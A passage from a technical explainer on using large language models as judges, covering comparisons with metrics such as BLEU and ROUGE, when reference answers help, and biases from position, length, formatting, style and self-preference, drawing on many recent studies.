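In English, the two reward models did about as well as ROUGE, much as in Chang and colleagues' study. But every prompted judge in the table did better than all three, beating ROUGE by 4 to 11 points. So an evaluator can match a reward model and still be clearly worse than an LLM judge.

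The judges' lead was smaller in Chinese, where GPT-4o was less than one point ahead of BERTScore. Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge in Lyu and colleagues' study, did far worse there than any metric. A judge that does well on one set of English instructions can evidently fail in another language.

All the evaluators also did far worse than people. One reason is that the judges rarely called a tie. GPT-4o recognised only 9.2% of the English pairs that the annotators had tied, and the other general-purpose judges recognised even fewer. Metrics and reward models had a similar problem, because their scores counted as tied only if they were equal to three decimal places.

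The judges had the reference in their prompts, and the annotators based their verdicts on it, so the study measures how well each evaluator compares an answer with a good reference. It doesn't show how the judges would have done without one. For advice or stories, the metrics would probably do worse than they did here.

### Where newer judges are likely to pull ahead

Fan and colleagues published their study in 2026, but its judges are much older than the best current models. The closest newer comparison is indirect. The best judge that Yang, Hou and Yang tested in 2026 agreed with 74.2% of the votes in their own sample from Chatbot Arena, the same as BLEU's figure with five references. This suggests that users' votes are hard to predict even for newer judges. The matching figures don't show that BLEU is as good as a current judge, because the samples differ and the researchers may have treated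 ties differently.

Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was hardly better than GPT-4o at matching people's preferences but much better at picking objectively correct answers. Current judges are therefore most likely to have improved on fact checking, calculations and questions about a passage, which are some of the tasks on which metrics did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B.

On brainstorming, a better judge might not agree with people much more than Llama 3.1 70B does, since that model already matched the other raters slightly more often than a person did (65.3% against 62.6%). BLEU and ROUGE can improve only with better references. Stronger models can now write those too, but even an excellent reference is only one of many good answers.

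## Does a reference answer make an LLM judge more reliable?

A correct reference answer makes an LLM judge much more reliable on questions with one right answer, especially questions the judge would get wrong itself. When many answers are good, a reference helps less and can make the judge less reliable. Giving the judge a wrong reference is usually worse than giving it none.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

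Like BLEU, an LLM judge with a reference answer compares the output with the reference, but it can compare their meaning rather than the words they share. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which presents the reference as a 5 out of 5 answer and describes each score from 1 to 5.

Thakur and colleagues told their human raters to accept any answer that means the same as a reference, even if it is wordy or adds correct details. If the reference is "December 20", then "December 20, in Paris" counts as correct, but "December" is wrong because it is less specific. An LLM judge can apply the same rules, but ROUGE-L can't and gives both answers 0.67.

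The method also works with long answers. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, uses three LLM judges to grade each essay against a reference solution, then takes the median score.

A reference should help because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving a problem. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference as one that works out its own answer and accepts whatever agrees with it. Suppose the judge can solve a share $c$ of questions that have $k$ possible answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Then:

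$$P(\text{accepts a correct answer}) = c, \qquad P(\text{accepts a wrong answer}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

A judge that can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions would accept 60% of the correct answers and 13% of the wrong ones. With an answer key, it should accept nearly all correct answers and almost no wrong ones, however hard the questions are.

The judge may reject a good answer because it differs from the reference. In the used-car example, the reference is "Check the brakes before you buy". A judge that only compares meanings would accept "Have a mechanic test how it stops", which is also about the brakes, but would reject "Look for rust on the frame", which is sensible safety advice about a different part of the car.

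### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges can grade answers to questions that they get wrong themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour each. In one question, the model has to calculate the expense for the first nine months of a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The answer is $7,875, because the accounts spread the total evenly over 24 months. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses.

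Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair. They did this without a reference, with a reference they had written, and with one written by a person. The table shows three judges' agreement with the human markers, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
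| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all three judges did far worse on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human reference removed most of that gap. Asking a judge to solve the problem first is only a partial remedy, because a judge's own reference helped when it was correct but otherwise made its judgments worse. Even among the GPT-4-written references supplied with MT-Bench, Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 they checked.

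A correct reference helps even if a model wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's references and 0.46 with none. Developers could therefore save money by having a model write the references and people check them.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the human references to BLEU, ROUGE and several embedding models. Every judge beat all of these when given the same references, but without them some judges did no better than the formulas. Comparing a metric that has a reference with a judge that doesn't therefore partly measures how much the reference helps.

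The human markers could see the references, as in Doostmohammadi and colleagues' study, but this matters little here because the questions have definite answers. Newer LLM judges can solve more of these questions themselves, so they would need the references less often.

Other studies have found similar problems when judges have no reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. Without the answer key, judges with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they accepted too many wrong answers. Adding a reference changed verdicts, as many as 85% of them in the most extreme case,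 and a comparison with human labels suggests that most of the changes were improvements.

The simple model doesn't predict this generosity, because a judge that accepted only answers matching its own would more often make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. But real judges read the answer before giving a verdict, and a plausible mistake can mislead them, as the wrong total for the books misled GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' example.

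### References and scoring criteria

Yamauchi and colleagues tested references on a wider range of tasks. They used BIGGENBench, which covers nine task types, including instruction following and reasoning, and has detailed scoring criteria written by people. They removed the reference, the criteria or both from the prompt, and averaged the judge's scores over five runs. The table gives the correlation between these averages and human scores.

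| The prompt includes | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and criteria | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

For GPT-4o, adding a reference raised the correlation by 0.104 without criteria in the prompt, but by only 0.028 with them. References and criteria seem to give the judge some of the same information about what a good answer should contain. Criteria helped more, perhaps because they don't single out one answer. They can also be short, since describing only the highest and lowest scores worked about as well as describing all five. Llama, the weaker judge, gained about twice as much from a reference as GPT-4o did, with or without criteria.

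The reference made the scores more valid but not more consistent. When the prompt included criteria, Krippendorff's alpha across GPT-4o's five runs was 0.908 with the reference and 0.921 without it.

### When the reference is one good answer among many

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested references on questions with one right answer and on news summaries. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Random guessing gives 0.5.

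The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it was given only the question and the answer, and 0.919 when it was also given a reference. Part of this gain comes from correct answers repeating the reference, which makes them easy to approve. Wrong answers allow a fairer comparison, and the judge identified 88% of them with the reference and 85% with a background text that contained the necessary facts.

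The 0.645 starting point is also low. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question and left only the answer, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. The judge rejected 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject anything different, much as *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumes. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

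The results for news summaries were very different. The judge had to find sentences that contained errors. It saw either the summary alone or the summary with the original article, a correct human-written summary, or both. Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that were justified.

| The judge also sees | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
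| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. This is probably because a summary leaves out most of an article, so two accurate summaries can include different facts. If a true sentence wasn't in the reference, the judge tended to call it unsupported, even when the article supported it. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article. They twice repeated the tests that included the reference and got almost the same results, but they used only one judge and one set of summaries.

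For tasks like this, the source text helps a judge more than a sample answer does. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check 1,100 claims against documents. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Having the documents mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. A short extract can be enough. In another test, the judge found 98% as many errors with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, as it did with the full text.

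### When the judge and the reference disagree

A reference can help only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones. They asked 13 judges to mark answers according to the reference, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. The judges often marked such answers as incorrect. GPT-4o's judging accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name for another's. When the replacement was plausible, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

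The judges seem to have relied on their own knowledge, since the drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference was the answer the judge would have given. Lee and colleagues found that larger models were no better at following the reference. But GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points, so the problem may be much smaller in current judges. Training a model to reason may matter more than its size. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it somewhat with plausible ones.

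Whether a judge should override a reference depends on which of them is wrong. A judge with outdated knowledge should follow a newer reference, and Lee and colleagues found that judges did so more readily for facts that change quickly. But if the reference is mistaken, a judge that overrides it can correctly accept a good answer, as Krumdick and colleagues occasionally observed.

In other studies, judges followed wrong references too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on tool calls, in which an AI agent has to supply the right values to a program. Replacing the correct value in the reference with a wrong one made judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often on two of the three tests. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given a deliberately false solution gave almost no marks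 to some correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues edited human references so that the final answers were wrong, and the judges' overall kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. Giving judges a reference for an unrelated question did not lower kappa (0.50).

These results may differ because the judges had different amounts of relevant knowledge. A model has probably seen the answer to a common science question many times, so a random name in its place is obviously wrong. A wrong value in a tool call or a long calculation is much harder to recognise.

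### Making a reference out of the answer

Because an open-ended instruction can have many good answers, *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) creates a new reference for each answer it evaluates. A language model revises the answer to improve it, using the instruction and the scoring criteria. A judge or a metric then compares the original answer with the revised version, which serves as the reference. For a pair of answers, the model revises one, chosen at random, using the other as guidance.

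In the used-car example, a good reviser would leave "Have a mechanic test how it stops" unchanged, so its BLEU score would rise from 0 to 1. The reviser might change only "radio" to "brakes" in "Check the radio before you buy", and that answer's BLEU score would stay at 0.50. BLEU would then rank the two answers correctly.

The table gives Kendall's tau between GPT-4's scores and human scores on four writing tasks. The second column shows how similar the human references were to the answers by BERTScore, where 100 means identical.

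| Task | Similarity of human reference | No reference | Human reference | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Describing data in words | 59 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Summarisation | 24 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Story writing | 13 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Human references helped the judge most with translation, where good answers resemble each other, and clearly hurt its scoring of stories. In one example, the story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human reference, the child chokes on it, while in the answer under review, he drops some apples he brought from class. People gave this answer an average of 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 when the reference was the human one, and 3 when the reference was a tidied-up version of the answer itself.

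The method also helped with general instructions. On average across three sets of answer pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people 74.9% of the time without a reference, 76.4% with its own answer as the reference, and 78.1% with a revised answer. Using GPT-4's own answer raised agreement from 72.6% to 79.9% on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair follows the instruction objectively better, but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.7% on AlpacaFarm, a set of more general instructions. Revised answers improved agreement on both. The extra model call doesn't explain the gain, since a majority vote over three judgements without a reference averaged only 76.0%.

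Metrics gained even more from references. With GPT-4's revisions as references, metrics such as BLEU agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 did when it judged without a reference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B either to revise answers or to judge them. With its revisions as references, BLEU agreed with people 60.0% of the time and ROUGE 59.0%, compared with 59.9% for the version trained as a judge. The metrics matched the trained judge, but they relied on a language model to first identify what was wrong with each answer.

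The similarity between a revised answer and the original therefore mostly measures how much the reviser changed, so it reflects the reviser's judgment rather than an independent standard. If the reviser overlooks a false claim, the claim appears in both texts and counts as a match. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which word group "Happy, Joyful" belongs to, and the two answers are "Happy -> Emotions" and "Emotions". The revised reference is "Emotions", and the judge correctly chooses the second answer, which is identical to it. This is very close to ordinary judging, because the reviser had in effect already chosen that answer.

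A reference can be useful even if it isn't independent, because revising an answer may expose flaws that a model misses when it only scores the answer. But revision is unlikely to help much when the model doesn't know the right answer, just as GPT-4o's own references made judging worse on questions it had got wrong. For tool calls, *Judges Follow the Reference* found that references derived from the full task history worked better than RevisEval's.

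### How much does the task fix?

How much a reference answer helps an LLM judge depends mainly on how far the task determines what a good answer must contain. The task determines almost everything in an accounting calculation but very little in a story. This also fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, in which a reference helped the judge with extraction and calculations but not with brainstorming.

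A reference can be less useful than a checklist when an instruction is exact about some things and leaves the rest open. Subramanian tested 14 judges that, like JEV, give a verdict without written reasoning. With a reference, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-5.6 did about as well with reasoning. But on a test of precise instructions, one small judge was right only 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. If a user bans commas, for example, good answers may have little in common except that they avoid commas. A checklist states that requirement directly, without the many irrelevant details in a reference.

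Even on factual questions, a match with the reference is more reliable evidence than a mismatch. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but was too strict on 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Developers can therefore usually trust a match, but should have the judge check other answers against independent facts before rejecting them.

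For more open requests, a reference may be most useful as a source of criteria. If experts agree that any good answer to the car question should recommend an inspection before payment, developers can add that requirement to the judge's prompt and leave out the rest of the reference.

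## Which features unrelated to quality sway an LLM judge?

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order of two answers, their length, formatting and tone, and whether the judge wrote one of them. These effects vary greatly between judges. Some leading judges now have little position bias, but studies that changed only an answer's length or formatting found strong preferences in several judges from 2025.

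### Position

Researchers measure position bias with an order swap, in which the judge compares the same two answers in both orders. If the answer shown first wins both times, the judge chose based on position.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped. A second statistic, often called position bias, is how far the first-placed answer's share of wins is from 50%. It can be low even when the flip rate is high, because flips towards first place and flips towards second place cancel out.

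Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25% to 50% from earlier studies. In 2026, they measured the flip rates of 17 judges and found averages of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. They also measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 judges, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The last column of the table shows how consistent each judge was when it judged the same pairs again.

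| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Consistency, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

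Qwen 3 8B has both the highest consistency and the highest position bias. This is possible because consistency is measured by repeating the test with the responses in the same order. A judge that can't decide between "Have a mechanic test how it stops" and "Look for rust on the frame", and so picks whichever comes first, will give the same verdict on every repeat but the opposite verdict if the order is swapped.

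The position bias figures are more useful for comparing judges than as exact percentages. When a judge picks the same response in both orders, each position gets one win. Without ties, a flip rate of 18.9% could therefore move a position's share of wins at most 9.5 points from an even split, but the figure for Qwen 3 8B is 19.2 points. Norman and colleagues may have included ties in the calculation, or reported the difference between the two orders.

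Other 2026 studies found larger effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had judges choose between two summaries without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120B's verdict flipped on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1's on 53%. On MT-Bench, where ties are possible, GPT-OSS-120B's flip rate was 5.2%. The lack of a tie option may explain part of this gap, because a judge that must choose between two similar texts has little difference in quality to base its choice on, but the tasks also differ.

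LLM judges can favour the answer shown second rather than the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries for which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one.

A judge that shows almost no position bias on one task can show it on another. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a research design with a version that contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, although its position bias on MT-Bench was near zero. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, it identified the flaw in 92% of its explanations for the correct choice. The order therefore affected its choice even when it could recognise the flaw.

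A judge can pass a test with two identical answers and still have position bias. Soumik (2026), in a study also titled *Judging the Judges*, gave this test to five judges in 2025 and found a bias of at most 0.04. But Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found that Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers, then chose by position on 58 of 60 pairs whose answers met the same requirements in different words. Gemini 2.5 Flash also passed Soumik's test, but had the second-highest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study.

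Randomising the order of the two answers, as AlpacaEval does, needs no extra calls and prevents either model from benefiting on average, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. Judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts conflict corrects single verdicts too, but it doubles the number of calls. In Soumik's study, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%, and that of the other four judges by 3 points or less. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better and a tie is therefore wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Part of that drop comes from pairs that a single call gets right only because of the order, which become ties when judged both ways.

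Encouraging ties in the prompt has a similar drawback. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, which reduced its false preferences between equally good answers from 25.8% to zero. But it also reduced how often the judge recognised an answer that met one more requirement, from 94% to 50%.

Reasoning may also reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no position bias in models that reason at length, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, not on judging. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning, so their figures may overstate the bias of judges that use it.

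### Length

In an early measurement of length bias, Dubois and colleagues (2024) told models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, judging its own answers, gave the concise ones a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary answers and the detailed ones 64.3%. Some of the detailed answers may have been better, but a one-sentence instruction about style should not change the win rate that much.

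Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

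The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term compares the general strength of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The third term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which may affect the two models differently.

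Suppose two models are equally good, so the first and third terms are zero, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1. The tested model's chance of winning is 68% if its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 72% if it is two standard deviations longer. To correct for length, the method sets the second term to zero, which returns both figures to 50%, and then averages the probabilities over all the instructions.

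With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The ranking of models also changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of Mistral with answers more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a difference just short of statistical significance.

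The correction needs no extra judge calls, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the estimate may be poor for a model that rarely varies its answer length, because the data contain too few shorter or longer answers from that model. The regression also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove credit that a thorough answer deserves.

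Norman and colleagues' results suggest that length bias has almost disappeared. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is weak evidence, because natural pairs of answers don't separate length from quality. If longer answers are often better, a good judge should choose them more often, and a correlation near zero could even mean that the judge undervalues them.

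The 21 correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, yet all 21 are closer to zero than that. Norman and colleagues don't explain how they turned A, B and tie into numbers. They judged each pair in both orders, so if they reversed the verdicts after a swap but not the length differences, the two orders would nearly cancel out even for a biased judge.

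Soumik's experiment changed length more directly. A model lengthened 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. The score in the last column is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. All five judges are also in Norman and colleagues' study.

| Judge | Correlation on natural pairs (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer version (Soumik) |
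|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Three of the five judges clearly favoured longer answers, which the correlations had not revealed. The experiment is small, and 16 of the 50 "expansions" came out shorter than the original. Soumik recoded the verdicts by actual length to correct an earlier calculation that had treated the first answer in every pair as the longer one. When the shorter answer was the complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, each of the five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

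Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, so newer judges may differ. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not help. It left Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference unchanged and moved GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26.

### Formatting and tone

Dubois and colleagues say that early judges rewarded features such as bullet points and other lists. Soumik measured this kind of preference by writing the same content once with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets, and once as plain prose. Each pair appeared in both orders. The table uses the same scale as before, and positive numbers mean a preference for Markdown.

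| Judge | All topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Formatting can make a technical answer easier to read, so some of this preference may be justified. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The 57% figure is very rough, because the two people, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on barely half of the pairs.

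Asking the judge to reason first reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but made their replies longer. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which takes few resources and is more thorough than asking the judge to reason first. Converting would be a mistake when the user asked for a table or a bulleted list, because the formatting is then part of the instruction.

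Two studies from 2026 varied other aspects of style, but neither tested instruction following. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 scientific ideas in different styles, such as an overconfident or visionary tone, and also made versions with weaker content. When a strong idea in plain language was compared with a weak one in persuasive language, the strong idea scored higher only 55.4% of the time.

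Ji and colleagues then trained a small module to give the judge a description of each text's style and a warning not to reward it. With the module, the strong idea won 89.9% of the time. The judge's scores still varied with style almost as much as before (by 0.501 points, down from 0.566), so most of the improvement came from better recognition of content. The module seems to have been trained on the same kinds of rewriting used in the test, so it may help less with unfamiliar styles.

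Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typing errors to texts in a test for social stereotypes. With errors in roughly a quarter of the words, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7% of its verdicts and Gemma 4 12B changed 1.2%, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Typing errors evidently have fairly little effect on current judges' verdicts, at least when the task is simple.

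Polished writing may also raise a judge's scores for unrelated qualities such as accuracy. Google's October 2026 guidance suggests using a separate judge for each criterion to limit this, according to Lagonsin's summary, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). Scoring five criteria then takes five calls instead of one.

### Self-preference

A model may choose its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. Early studies often failed to separate these explanations. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognise those summaries as their own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated that study and three others with a stricter comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

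One study measured self-preference using cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, so choosing it was a mistake. The study then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one by another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, the mistake had nothing to do with authorship. On AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 32.7% for other models' worse answers, so self-preference accounted for only 4.9 points.

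Across all experiments, this kind of general error accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder was larger for some judges, such as Gemma 2 9B, for which it was 22.9 points on AlpacaEval. Most judges were from 2024 or earlier.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. Each model then judged pairs that contained its own answer, and pairs by other models only:

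$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{own answer wins in both orders}) - P(\text{a given other answer wins in both orders})$$

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured others', and three had no clear preference. More capable models were not reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against 43.4% for the comparison answer, a self-preference of 0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers.

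These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly identifying which answers are equally good. Three experts agreed with the two models' grouping of difficult cases 79.8% of the time. The comparison also doesn't control for a preference for a style that the judge's own answers happen to have, because the other answer is arbitrary. A judge that scores lists higher and also writes lists would appear to favour itself, which would still be unfair to its competitors but wouldn't require it to recognise its own writing.

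An LLM judge's preference for its own outputs does not always change the ranking. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order.

Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, even without names, every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, and removing the scoring criteria did not weaken it. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having the judge pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and declaring the answer that won the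 most criteria the winner. This method needs only a longer prompt and reply, but most of the bias remained.

Developers can avoid this bias by choosing a judge from a different family than any of the models under comparison, because the medical judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. When every major family is in the comparison, a panel of judges from different families can at least spread the bias, but each additional judge adds to the cost.

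### Preferences that people share

People also tend to like long and polished answers. Dubois and colleagues recall that AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for the judge's length and style biases because the human raters in their data had similar ones. Since human ratings are the standard for measuring a judge, removing these shared biases could lower its agreement with people.

This defence is fair only when the judge's preference is about as strong as people's. In Soumik's study, the four judges that favoured Markdown favoured it much more than the two people did. Length control also brought AlpacaEval closer to users' votes, which suggests that the judge had favoured long answers more than users do. The defence doesn't apply to self-preference, since the human raters hadn't written any of the answers.

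### What metrics reward instead

Reference-based metrics have no position bias, because they score each answer separately. But answers score higher the more they resemble the reference, even in incidental features such as length. If the reference is "Check the brakes before you buy", an answer that repeats it and adds six words scores 0.67 on ROUGE-L instead of 1, whether the added words are padding or useful advice. A metric like this therefore favours answers of about the reference's length, whereas a judge with length bias favours longer answers regardless of the reference.

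Reference-based metrics are also more sensitive to spelling than a good judge. If the reference is "Check the brakes before you buy", ROUGE-L gives 0.83 to both "Check the brkaes before you buy" and "Check the radio before you buy" because each has one unmatched word, although only the second gives bad advice.

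## Does an LLM judge notice wrong answers and broken instructions?

Current LLM judges usually notice a wrong answer to a problem they could solve themselves. They are worse at noticing that an answer breaks part of an instruction, especially a part about tone or context. In one test, seven inexpensive judges missed about two thirds of the small edits that made a scientific claim stronger than its evidence.

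### Invariance and sensitivity

A useless judge that gives every answer 3 out of 5 would get a perfect score on a test that changes only irrelevant features, such as position, length or formatting. It rightly ignores the typing error in "Check the brkaes before you buy", but it also gives the same score to "Check the radio before you buy".

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, therefore measures two probabilities, invariance ($S$) and sensitivity ($R$):

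$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{the edit leaves the relevant quality alone})$$

$$R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the edit changes the relevant quality})$$

The judge that always gives a 3 has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit, even a corrected typo, would have the reverse. Both judges are useless and both average 0.5, so researchers have to report the two numbers separately.

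The criterion determines which probability an edit belongs to. Rewriting an answer in formal language should affect its score for friendliness but not for accuracy. The change from "before" to "after" in the car-inspection advice shows that the size of the edit doesn't matter.

If a judge gives scores, researchers also have to choose a cutoff to turn them into verdicts. Moving the cutoff can raise sensitivity but lower invariance, so a fair comparison uses judges with similar invariance.

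### Small edits to scientific claims

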